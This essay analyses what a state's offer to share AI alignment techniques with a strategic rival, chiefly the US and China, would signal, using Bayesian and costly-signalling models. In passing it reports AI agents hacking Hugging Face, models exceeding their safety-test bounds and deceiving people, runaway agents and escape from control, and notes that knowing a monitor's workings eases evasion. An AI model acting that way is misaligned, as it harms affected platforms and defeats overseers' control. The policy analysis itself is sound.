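# What offering AI alignment techniques to a strategic rival signals

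## What an offer of alignment techniques is and how a signal works

AI alignment techniques are methods for making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, or for checking that it does. Companies, universities and a few government institutes develop them. People occasionally propose that a state offer such techniques to a strategic rival, a state that competes with it for power and might use an advantage against it. The usual argument is that badly controlled AI is dangerous for everyone, whoever owns it. But an offer also gives the rival evidence about the state that makes it. The rival might conclude that the state means no harm, that it is afraid of its own systems, or that it has a hidden motive. The question matters most for the United States and China, whose companies make the most powerful models and whose governments returned to official talks on AI risk in 2026.

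### What would change hands

Four kinds of alignment work come up most often. In training from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to work out what it represents and why it acts as it does. Evaluations test, usually before release, what a model can do and how it behaves when it has a chance to misbehave. Monitoring means using software or people to watch a system while it works and stop it when it oversteps.

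Some alignment techniques are easier to share than others. Training on human feedback did much to turn raw text predictors into commercial products, so a state that shares a better version of it also shares some capability. Sharing evaluations reveals what the sender worries about, and the recipient can train a model to pass them. Monitoring tools seem the least awkward to share, although a suspicious recipient might wonder whether they also send other data back to the sender.

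The main reason a state would want its rival to have alignment techniques is the risk of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct or stop it. Such a system may not stay inside its own country. In July 2026 about 700 agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) from the American company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) links the episode to growing calls for common safety standards. *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, a German Marshall Fund commentary by Dylan Welch, lists other models that have since gone outside the bounds of their safety tests, including Google's Gemini and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Laboratories in both countries have the problem, so each government has some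 reason to care whether the other's laboratories fix it.

An AI accident can also look like an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". There will be fewer of these scares if fewer of a rival's AI systems escape its control.

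A government may also offer techniques to learn about its rival. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports the view of former US officials that safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Sharing techniques would plausibly do the same, since the recipient's questions would show how advanced its work is. Most governments would probably have both this motive and a more generous one.

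### Forms of offer

Open publication is the loosest form of offer. A laboratory or government institute publishes a method for anyone to use. The rival gets the technique, but it's a stretch to call this an offer because it isn't addressed to the rival.

In a private transfer, officials or scientists pass a method to their counterparts without telling the public, so critics at home can't object and third countries can't observe. In joint research, people from both sides work on the same problem, and each side reveals some of what its own people know. In a public proposal, a president or minister announces a willingness to share before anything has been transferred, and a transfer may never follow.

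These can be combined, as when a leader announces an exchange and technicians then conduct it in private. Companies, not governments, own most of the techniques, which complicates a government's offer. Lim and Kok point out that the American proposal of September 2026 for an AI alert system leaves out the private sector. An offer of alignment techniques would have the same gap, because a US president who wanted to share OpenAI's or Anthropic's methods would first have to obtain them.

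When a company publishes a safety paper, a rival may see it as an act of the company's government, even though the government has done nothing. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation (training a model on the output of someone else's), and added that this likely happened with "Chinese government awareness". Beijing called the accusation groundless. If Washington treats what Chinese firms do as evidence about the Chinese state, Chinese analysts can treat what American firms do as evidence about the US government.

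### Sender, receiver and type

In the standard model that economists and political scientists use for situations like this one, the sender is the state that makes the offer and the receiver is the state that interprets it. The sender knows something about itself that the receiver does not, called its type. Here the type might be the sender's intentions, or how far it trusts its own AI. Before any offer, the receiver assigns each type a probability, called the prior. After seeing the offer, it uses Bayes' rule to revise the prior to a posterior.

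Take a receiver that considers only intentions. It gives a probability of 0.3 that the sender is benign, with no plan to exploit its rival, and 0.7 that it is exploitative. It also expects a benign sender to make an offer with probability 0.8 and an exploitative sender to make one with probability 0.4. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for any others. Then an offer arrives:

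P(benign, given the offer) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 0.46

A benign sender was twice as likely as an exploitative one to make the offer, so the offer doubled the receiver's odds of benign intent, from 3:7 to 6:7. The receiver still thinks the sender is slightly more likely to be exploitative than benign. The same offer would double any receiver's odds, but this makes little difference to one that was very suspicious to begin with. A prior of 0.05 would rise to just under 0.10.

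The absence of an offer is also evidence. With these numbers, a receiver that expected an offer and got none should lower its probability that the sender is benign from 0.3 to about 0.13. The drop is this large only because the example makes offers so common. Suppose instead that benign senders make an offer 2% of the time and exploitative ones 1% of the time, which is probably more realistic for rival powers. An offer would still raise the probability to 0.46, because the ratio is still two to one, but the absence of an offer would lower it only to just under 0.30.

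People mainly argue about the 0.8 and the 0.4, the receiver's guesses about how likely each kind of sender is to make an offer. Two analysts in Beijing might trust Washington equally beforehand and still disagree about these numbers. If one of them thinks exploitative senders are more likely to share and swaps the two figures, the same offer would lower that analyst's trust to about 0.18.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

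Some acts barely change what the receiver believes, because every type of sender would perform them. Cheap talk is a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua's account as relayed by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He may well have meant it, but a leader with the opposite plan could have said it just as easily. Two parties who want partly the same thing can often still tell each other useful facts through cheap talk, but the more they are rivals, the less each can rely on it.

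A costly signal is an act that is informative because a different type of sender would lose too much by doing it. A long warranty on a washing machine is a standard example. A firm that knows its machines break down would lose money on the repairs, so buyers can learn something from the warranty that they can't learn from advertising.

An offer of alignment techniques falls between the two. Copying a method takes almost no resources. Any harm to the sender comes later and depends on what is in the package. The rival may use it to build better systems or learn how the sender tests its own, and politicians at home may attack the government for helping a competitor. The offer separates the types, meaning that they act differently and the receiver can tell them apart, only if the prospect of such harm would deter an exploitative sender. If it would not, the types pool, meaning that they act alike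 and the receiver learns nothing. In the example, if both probabilities are 0.8, the posterior is 0.3, the same as the prior.

The example also leaves out how worried the sender is about its own AI. A receiver may want to know this as well as the sender's intentions, and one offer can change its estimates of both. The receiver may care more about the sender's worry, because learning that a rival is benign but can't control its systems isn't obviously reassuring.

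### Where the idea entered AI policy

The idea of sharing safety technology with a rival entered AI policy through a comparison with nuclear weapons. Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation, and American officials in the 1960s saw a benefit in the Soviet Union having them too. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), an article by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding on when states share nuclear safety technology with each other, reports Matheny's phrase. It also cites a similar 2021 recommendation from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence. The two proposals are not fully independent, because Matheny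 was a member of that commission.

The comparison with a lock on a bomb is appealing, but it has one weakness that affects the message. A lock does not make a bomb more powerful, whereas some alignment techniques make a model more useful. A rival that knows this will ask why the sender is willing to share those techniques.

### The official US–China record

American and Chinese delegations first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of the technology, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and they issued no joint statement. The two sides held no second round under President Biden.

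AI came up again at the Beijing summit of May 2026. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that the two sides were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the strongest models. The protocol concerns misuse by outsiders, not models that disobey their developers. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China, and that this lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails. He took a rival's interest in safety as a sign that the rival was behind.

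Accounts differ on what the summit settled. Chow says the two countries agreed there to launch a new round of safety talks, while Lim and Kok say the leaders discussed a dialogue without formalising it. Lim and Kok's account fits better with what happened in September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and announced that the dialogue now existed. He also said the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. According to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞), he wanted a common understanding of the main risks, including runaway agents.

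According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese commerce ministry called the New York session the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism. Because AI is now discussed alongside tariffs, either side could interpret an offer about AI safety as a move in the trade talks. A few days later, Trump and Xi met at the White House and agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due in November.

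The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, and Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Trump announced "joint guardrails" on his return but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

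It is less clear whether the dialogue due that month took place. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News group, said both sides had confirmed a session for the 27th, but that date is uncorroborated. 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column that the Chinese business outlet Caixin ran on 24 November, still described the dialogue as due.

Neither government appears to have publicly offered the other alignment techniques. The nearest thing is a line in a speech Bessent gave in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices" on testing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of them. Evaluations are alignment techniques when they check whether a model does what its developers intend, so his remark is at least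 related. But Bessent was describing what he expected from a meeting, the exchange would go both ways, and "best practices" could mean little more than comparing checklists.

The Chinese side seems to have had other priorities. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, describes the November agenda based on accounts from people involved in the negotiations. The two governments would agree on what counts as a serious risk, then on which incidents to report and how quickly, and would bring more countries into the discussion. The commentary does not mention sharing techniques.

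A private offer may exist without outsiders knowing. With no public offer to study, the evidence on how Beijing or Washington would interpret one has to be indirect. It comes from nuclear rivals that faced similar offers and from experiments on how people judge an adversary's concessions.

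## The view that an offer shows benign intent

People who want a state to share alignment techniques with its rival often say the offer would reassure the rival that the state does not intend to exploit it. They reason that a state planning to use AI against its rival would be happy to see the rival's systems fail, so it would keep its best safety methods to itself. A state that shares them is therefore less likely to have such a plan. How much less likely depends on how much a hostile state and a benign one would each lose by sharing.

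### The case for reassuring Beijing

Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argue that Washington should reassure Beijing that it does not mean to destabilise the Communist Party's rule. They expect China to build very powerful AI whatever the United States does. American export controls on chips slow China down, but China has plenty of skilled engineers, and the United States can't rely on adding computing power to stay ahead because the returns diminish. But Washington can still influence how threatened Chinese leaders feel.

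If the Chinese Communist Party saw American AI as a threat to its survival, Brundage and Werner think it might invade Taiwan sooner or merge China's AI industry into one national champion. They also expect threatened leaders to cut corners on safety, whereas reassured leaders would have "more breathing room to take appropriate precautions". So reassurance might make Chinese AI safer even if the United States shared no techniques. A Chinese laboratory may not use an excellent monitoring tool if doing so takes two months and the government believes it is in a race for survival.

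Brundage and Werner recommend that the US government signal goodwill by spending money on security that benefits everyone, such as fixing vulnerabilities in open-source code. They don't propose giving China alignment techniques for that purpose. They support sharing safety lessons "where appropriate", but mainly because they think it would make American products more attractive abroad. They also reject the rule that states should compete on all capabilities and share all safety work, because the two are too entangled.

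*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends something close to that rule. The author imagines that the United States has found a better way to detect deceptive outputs from a model. If it classifies the method, it has a temporary safety advantage, but its adversaries keep using worse methods and the risk that someone loses control does not change. If it publishes the method, it keeps its lead in capabilities and its adversaries become safer. The author concludes that publishing alignment methods "costs nothing strategically".

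The author concedes that mixed methods, such as training on human feedback, are an exception. For these, the author would remove the details that help with capabilities and accept a small loss where that isn't possible. The author also expects government agencies to refuse to publish unless the law makes them. If publication were compulsory, Beijing would learn something about American law but not much about the president's intentions.

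The post is mainly about reducing risk, and its claim that publishing sacrifices nothing is a good reason to publish. But that claim should not reassure Beijing, because a state with hostile plans would also lose nothing by publishing.

### Four ways for a signal to be costly

The theory of costly signals between states mostly concerns threats. Leaders who would fight and leaders who are bluffing both want an opponent to believe they would fight. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can show that he is not bluffing. He can tie his hands, usually by making a public commitment that voters would punish him for breaking, or he can sink costs by doing something costly at the outset, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's models leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes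 war more likely.

Real signals rarely only sink costs or only tie hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilisation does both, because it costs money whatever happens next and also improves the chance of winning a war. When he put both effects in one model, bluffing became possible again.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two types differ in whether the sender incurs the cost now or later, and whether the amount depends on what the sender goes on to do. These distinctions allow four combinations, and Quek called the two that Fearon had not covered instalment costs and reducible costs. An instalment cost is one the sender will incur in future whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's territory. (The cost of building the base is sunk.) A reducible cost is one the sender incurs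 now and can partly recover by keeping its word. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters, which are expensive but make a war less costly if it comes.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies all four to AI:

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test AI models |
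| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender can win some of it back | Investment in more interpretable models |

The last example matters most here because interpretability is an alignment technique. A developer pays for the research up front and later recoups some of the cost by understanding its systems better. It does so whether or not its government is benign, so interpretability may be a costly signal that the developer takes safety seriously, but it's a poor signal of how the developer's country will treat its rivals.

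An offer of alignment techniques could involve any of the four kinds of costly signal. A president who publicly promises to share evaluations every year ties his hands to some extent, because critics and allies will notice if he stops. The transfer itself is closest to a sunk cost, because the sender can't take the method back, whatever either side does next. Having engineers help the rival use the method for several years is an instalment cost. A reducible cost is harder to arrange, because the sender would have to bear a cost that it recovers only if it behaves well.

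### The games in "Demonstrating Restraint"

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, reverse Fearon's problem. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would leave them alone even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on them. They worry that a frightened adversary might start a preventive war before the United States gained that advantage.

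The games share one basic form. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal of some size, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival attacks, both sides lose W. If it waits, the United States gets its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. An aggressive United States would gain G from doing so, and a restrained one would gain nothing. The rival would lose L if exploited, and L is greater than W, so it would rather fight early than be exploited.

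In this game, sunk costs can't show which type the United States is. A restrained United States would accept a cost of up to W for a signal that prevents the war. An aggressive one would accept up to W + G, because it would avoid the war and also get to dominate its rival afterwards. The aggressive type would therefore accept any cost that the restrained type would. Instalment costs can't distinguish the two types either, for the same reason.

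Tied hands work better. Suppose the United States arranges to lose at least G if it exploits its advantage. Then even an aggressive United States would hold back, so the rival has no reason to attack, even though it still doesn't know which type it faces. Patell and Guest find that tied hands reveal the type only in a special case, where an aggressive state would rather fight an early war than hold an advantage it can't use. Reducible costs behave much like tied hands. They propose, among other things, that the United States keep many of its AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction, which could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked.

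They raise two further difficulties. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that a restrained government may become aggressive, or lose office to one that is. If the rival puts the probability of this at p, it will attack once p exceeds W/L, where W is its loss from a war and L is its loss from being exploited. If being exploited would be ten times worse for it than a war, the threshold is 10%.

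Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is very hard to demonstrate when a rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. They are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure whether such an advantage is possible, or whether Washington would abuse it. Such a rival may need only a little more reassurance to decide against war.

They propose diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, closer congressional oversight of secret weapons programmes and decisions to use force, and some more speculative schemes, such as the chip scheme. They don't recommend sharing safety methods with a rival. The closest they come is considering government spending on making models follow those documents, but they doubt this would signal much on its own, because developers and governments want obedient models anyway.

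### Building trust in small steps

The political scientist Andrew Kydd is more optimistic about costly signals. His theory, from a 2000 article and a 2005 book, is about the security dilemma, in which states that don't want to attack each other compete because neither can be sure of the other's intentions. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) gives a simple version of his model, in which two states choose at the same time whether to cooperate in each of two rounds. The first round matters less than the second.

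A benign state gets 2 if both states cooperate, 1 if it exploits a cooperative partner, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if its partner exploits it. A hostile state's payoffs are the same, except that it gets 2 from exploiting a cooperative partner and 1 from mutual cooperation. Each state starts with a prior probability that the other is benign, which Kydd calls trust.

Suppose trust is 0.2 and the first round is worth a fraction α of the second. A hostile state that takes advantage in the first round gains 0.2 × 2α = 0.4α on average and ends any cooperation. If it cooperates first and takes advantage in the second round, it loses 0.6α on average and then gains 0.4. It therefore prefers to take advantage at once if α is above 0.4. A benign state that cooperates in the first round loses 0.4α on average, then gains 0.4 from cooperating with a benign partner in the second. If it refuses, it gains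 0.2α and nothing afterwards, so it prefers to cooperate if α is below about 0.67.

Between 0.4 and 0.67, benign and hostile states act differently, and a state that cooperates in the first round has proved itself benign. Kydd showed that such a range always exists, however little the states trust each other, though with less trust they have to start with something smaller. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, had argued that no such range exists in practice, because a cooperative act would be either too dangerous for a benign state or so low in risk that a hostile state might do it too.

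The range can be very narrow, though. With the same payoffs and trust of 0.05, it runs from 0.10 to about 0.11, so a government would have to judge the importance of a first exchange very precisely to land inside it. When Yoder and Haynes ran the game in a laboratory, participants also cooperated less than the model predicts.

For AI, the first round might be a swap of evaluations for one type of dangerous behaviour, followed by a swap of more valuable methods. A state could cheat by accepting the other side's methods and sending back something useless or out of date. The swap would have to matter enough to tempt a hostile state to cheat, which may be difficult to arrange. Kydd applied his theory to the end of the Cold War, when Soviet withdrawals from Afghanistan and eastern Europe convinced American leaders that Mikhail Gorbachev was different. By withdrawing, an expansionist Soviet Union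 would have given up exactly what it wanted. It's hard to think of an alignment technique that would hurt an exploitative state nearly as much to give away.

### What an offer costs the sender

An offer may reduce the sender's lead, both because some techniques also make models more useful and because a rival that no longer has to solve a safety problem can move its researchers to other work. A state that plans to exploit its lead should mind this more than one that doesn't. But many benign governments also care a great deal about being ahead.

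An offer can also expose weaknesses in the sender's AI systems. Tests for deception show the rival how the sender's models have deceived people, and knowing how a monitor works makes it easier to evade. This exposure, too, is probably worse for an exploitative sender than for a benign one, because the exploitative one plans to rely on those systems against the state that now knows their flaws.

Domestic critics will attack the offer in the same way whatever the government's real plans are. The attacks may even hurt a benign leader more, because an exploitative leader can tell his allies in private that the offer is a trick.

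### When an offer separates the types

These costs can go into a small model. The sender gains b when its rival's AI becomes safer. It gains r from being believed to be benign. The offer costs it c, and this cost is higher for an exploitative sender. A sender that makes the offer gets b + r − c, and one that doesn't gets nothing, so a sender makes the offer whenever b + r is more than c. Benign senders make it and exploitative ones don't when

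c(benign) < b + r < c(exploitative)

In an invented example, b is 2, r is 3, and the cost is 4 for a benign sender and 7 for an exploitative one. The benign sender gains 5 at a cost of 4, so it makes the offer. The exploitative sender would gain 5 at a cost of 7, so it doesn't. A receiver that sees an offer can therefore be sure the sender is benign.

If b rises to 5, perhaps because the sender has become much more worried about accidents in the rival's laboratories, both types gain 8 from an offer. That is more than either loses by making one, so both do. A receiver that thought the sender was 30% likely to be benign still thinks so afterwards, because the offer gave it no information about the sender's intentions.

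This simple version gives the sender the full 3 for being believed, even when the receiver has good reason to doubt it. Suppose instead that the sender gets 3 multiplied by the receiver's posterior probability that it is benign, and that the receiver takes a sender that makes no offer to be exploitative. With b at 5, exploitative senders would then make the offer about 21% of the time. If they made it more often, the receiver would trust offers too little for the deception to be worthwhile, and if they made it less often, the receiver would trust offers enough that more exploitative senders would try. An offer would raise the receiver's probability that the sender is benign from 0.3 to 0.67. With b at 6 it would rise only to 0.33, and once b is above 6.1 both types always make the offer and the receiver learns nothing from it.

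The offer can also fail to inform if b is below 1, because a benign sender then gains less than the 4 it would lose by offering, so neither type makes an offer. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) makes a similar point about companies: even well-intentioned ones may be unable to afford better practices in a competitive industry. It also stresses that a signal's meaning depends on the incentives around it. If competition is fierce enough that even a friendly state would lose too much by sharing, Beijing shouldn't take the lack of an offer from Washington as proof of hostility.

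### The problem of self-interest

The main objection to treating an offer as a sign of goodwill is that the stronger a country's selfish reasons for sharing alignment techniques, the less sharing them reveals about its intentions. Those reasons get stronger each time an AI model from either country goes outside the bounds of its safety tests.

To persuade American politicians, advocates emphasise that sharing requires little sacrifice and serves American interests. Chinese analysts can read the same arguments, and will reasonably conclude that the United States could make an offer without friendly intent. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* is an extreme case because it claims that publishing requires no sacrifice. Brundage and Werner's proposal has a milder version of the problem, since American companies also run the open-source code that the government would be fixing.

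The objection applies only to what the offer signals. Washington may still have good reason to share the techniques, even if Beijing draws no conclusion about American motives.

One reply is that the selfish gain may differ between the two types. A state that hopes to dominate its rival might welcome accidents there, as long as they stay inside the rival's borders. If b is 5 for a benign sender and only 3 for an exploitative one, the exploitative sender would gain 6 and lose 7 by making the offer, so the types separate again. Advocates of reassurance start from this intuition. It is weakest for the accidents people worry about most, in which a system escapes its operators and causes damage abroad.

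A second reply is that exploitative senders may value their lead more than the example assumes. If such a sender loses 10 instead of 7 by making the offer, the offer is informative even when b is 5 for everyone. But the sender would need to hand over something that reduces its lead. Evaluations and monitoring tools would hardly do so, so offering them tends to reveal little about intentions. Better training methods might, but the sender's own critics would fight hardest to keep those at home.

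Patell and Guest's result on sunk costs also counts against this reply. An exploitative state gains more from being believed than a benign one does, because it can then exploit a rival that has relaxed. If r is 3 for a benign sender and 6 for an exploitative one, the exploitative sender loses 10 by making the offer but gains 11 from it, so it makes the offer after all. Which effect is larger depends on the package and on how much the sender expects to gain from a lead. For a package of evaluations, the gain from being believed probably matters more, because the sender gives up so little by sharing them.

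Repeated offers can separate benign senders from exploitative ones when a single offer would not. A second offer usually benefits the sender less than the first, because the rival already has the most useful techniques, but it may cost just as much. Suppose, as before, that each offer costs a benign sender 4 and an exploitative sender 7. The sender's direct benefit, b, is 5 for the first offer and 2 for the second, and the receiver gives credit worth 3 only after both. A benign sender that makes both offers gains 10 at a total cost of 8. An exploitative sender would gain 10 at a cost of 14, and would lose 2 if it stopped after the first offer, so it makes neither. If the receiver gave full credit after a single offer, both types would make it.

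A patient exploitative state could still go along with this if the prize at the end were large enough. In Kydd's model, hostile states cooperate in the first round when the stakes are low and the other side is already fairly trusting, then take advantage in the second. Governments also change, so an American offer in 2026 would be evidence about an administration whose term ends in January 2029. Patell and Guest think regular diplomacy helps because it keeps renewing the evidence about what a government wants. Regular offers could do the same if the next administration kept making them.

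## The view that an offer admits fear of one's own systems

A frightened state has a reason to offer alignment techniques whether its intentions are benign or exploitative, because an accident in a rival's laboratory could hurt it either way. The rival may therefore learn little from the offer about the sender's intentions, but quite a lot about how worried the sender is. If Washington offers Beijing a way to keep AI under control, Chinese officials may conclude that Washington doubts it can control its own systems.

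### From remedy to fear

The argument is that a government offering a remedy takes the danger seriously, and so has probably seen it. Since a government knows its own country's systems far better than anyone else's, it has probably seen the danger at home.

An offer to share alignment techniques is fairly good evidence that the president making it believes AI poses a real danger. Critics will attack him for sharing safety methods with a rival, and he is unlikely to accept that for the sake of a danger he thinks is imaginary. He might do so if the offer was a small concession in a trade negotiation and his officials chose alignment techniques because they thought the country would lose little by sharing them.

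The second step is weaker. People worried about losing control of AI for decades before any system made that possible, so a government can take the danger seriously from reading about it, without having seen it in its own systems.

The third step fails if the sender fears only its rival's systems. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that Chinese projects would "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Someone who believes this could offer China alignment techniques without admitting any problem in America. Shultz calls the claim about American companies "patently untrue" and points out that OpenAI had just disclosed six more examples of worrying behaviour by its models. Chinese officials would probably agree with Shultz.

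Even if all three steps hold, the sender may have found the problem and then fixed it. A car maker that shares a repair for faulty brakes once made cars with faulty brakes, but its newer cars may be fine. Alignment techniques are less reassuring, because no known technique works on every kind of misbehaviour. A rival that receives a good method for detecting deception should conclude that the sender's models have tried to deceive people, and that the sender now catches them more often than before.

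Some organisations also share safety methods routinely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he founded the company partly so that others could adopt the safety techniques it published. A company with this policy will publish whether or not it is worried at the time, so a rival can't learn much about its current fears from one more paper. Governments don't routinely share safety methods with their rivals, so an official offer would reveal more.

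### Intent and fear in one calculation

A receiver can estimate together whether the sender is benign and whether the sender is fearful, meaning that it seriously distrusts its own AI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the receiver gives a probability of 0.3 that the sender is benign and 0.4 that it is fearful, and treats the two as independent. The sender could then be any of four types (benign or not, and fearful or not), and the receiver expects each type to make an offer with a different probability.

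| Type of sender | Prior | Probability of an offer | Posterior after an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign and fearful | 0.12 | 0.9 | 0.29 |
| Benign and unafraid | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Exploitative and fearful | 0.28 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Exploitative and unafraid | 0.42 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

The total probability of an offer is 0.372, and Bayes' rule then gives the last column. An offer raises the probability that the sender is benign (the sum of the first two rows) from 0.3 to 0.44, and the probability that it is fearful (the sum of the first and third rows) from 0.4 to 0.74.

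The offer multiplies the odds that the sender is fearful by about 4.3 and the odds that it is benign by only 1.8. Fear matters more in this example because it makes even an exploitative sender six times as likely to share. After the offer, the receiver's best single guess is that the sender is both exploitative and fearful, which is presumably not what the sender wanted to convey.

Once the offer is made, evidence that the sender is afraid also becomes evidence against benign intent. If the receiver's spies later confirm that the sender is frightened, the receiver should lower its probability of benign intent from 0.44 to 0.39, because fear is enough to explain the offer. If the spies report that the sender is calm, the receiver should raise the probability to 0.56, because an exploitative state with no fear of accidents would hardly ever share.

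How much an offer reveals also depends on what the receiver believed about the sender's fear beforehand:

| Prior that the sender is fearful | Posterior that it is fearful | Posterior that it is benign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.40 |

If everyone already thinks the sender fears its own systems, an offer reveals almost nothing new. But the sender also gains a little less trust, because the receiver can easily attribute the offer to fear.

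These results depend on the assumption that fearful senders offer much more often than unafraid ones. If states shared alignment techniques as routinely as they share weather data, fearful and unafraid states would be about equally likely to offer, and an offer would be almost no evidence of fear. No state currently shares alignment techniques with its rivals that routinely.

### Threats that depend on distrusted systems

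A country's fear of its own AI systems matters to a rival partly because of deterrence, which means discouraging an opponent from acting by threatening a response that the opponent believes would follow. If the United States threatened to answer an invasion of Taiwan with cyberattacks planned and carried out by AI agents, Chinese planners would want to know whether the agents could do the job and whether a president would dare to use them.

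Suppose the United States would gain 10 from using the agents and lose 100 if it lost control of them. The president would use them only if he thought the chance of losing control was below 10%. If Beijing had assumed that he put it at 5%, and an offer of alignment techniques convinced Beijing that he put it at 15%, his threat to use the agents would no longer be credible. This would happen although the agents would be as good as before, because Beijing would have learned what the president thinks of them, which is what an offer is most likely to reveal.

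Admitting this fear weakens a state's threats, but only those that depend on AI systems acting with little supervision. An admission about AI agents shouldn't make anyone doubt American submarines. It may not affect older military software either, since people mostly worry about losing control of the newest and most independent systems. The problem would grow if a state came to rely on those newer systems for its defence.

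In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. A Chinese planner who asked this question might worry less about American domination. In the games Patell and Guest studied, a rival attacks early because it expects the United States to exploit a decisive advantage. If the rival thought Washington would be too afraid of its own AI to do this, it would have less reason to attack. So an admission of fear could weaken an American promise to defend Taiwan and also make a preventive war less likely.

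However, a government that fears its own AI must think the AI can do serious damage, and a rival may draw the same conclusion. On 13 September 2026, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that the most advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, might endanger China's critical computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. By then the Chinese press had spent weeks reporting that American companies could not always control their models. Chen was arguing for stronger AI security, so he had a reason to make the threat sound serious. Still, there is no sign that the companies' trouble controlling their models made him think American AI was a less effective weapon.

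### Grounds for sabotage

A rival might also treat an admission of fear as a reason to attack the AI project itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), an idea borrowed from the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, every state holds back because AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, for example through cyberattacks, and a state that pushes towards a dominant AI system can expect its rivals to disable the project. The three say they are describing a situation that may soon exist and are not advocating attacks.

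*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a version of this arrangement and gives two motives for sabotage. A state may fear that its rival will gain a strategic advantage, or that its rival is developing misaligned AI. An offer of alignment techniques could weaken the first fear, because it is evidence that the sender means well, and strengthen the second, because it is also evidence that the sender can't fully control what it is building.

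The two effects can be compared using the numbers from the first table. Suppose the rival would lose 5 on average to an exploitative sender, and 20 to an AI system that escaped from the sender's laboratories. The rival thinks the chance of an escape is 20% if the sender fears its own systems and 2% if it doesn't. Before the offer, a rival that left the sender alone would expect to lose 3.5 to exploitation and 1.8 to accidents, or 5.3 in total. After the offer, it would expect to lose 2.8 and 3.1, or 5.9 in total. The rival now trusts the sender more but has a slightly stronger reason to sabotage it.

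The result changes if an accident abroad would do less damage. With damage of 8 instead of 20, the expected loss falls from 4.2 to 4.1. Both changes are small, so an offer would push a rival into sabotage only if the rival was already close to choosing it.

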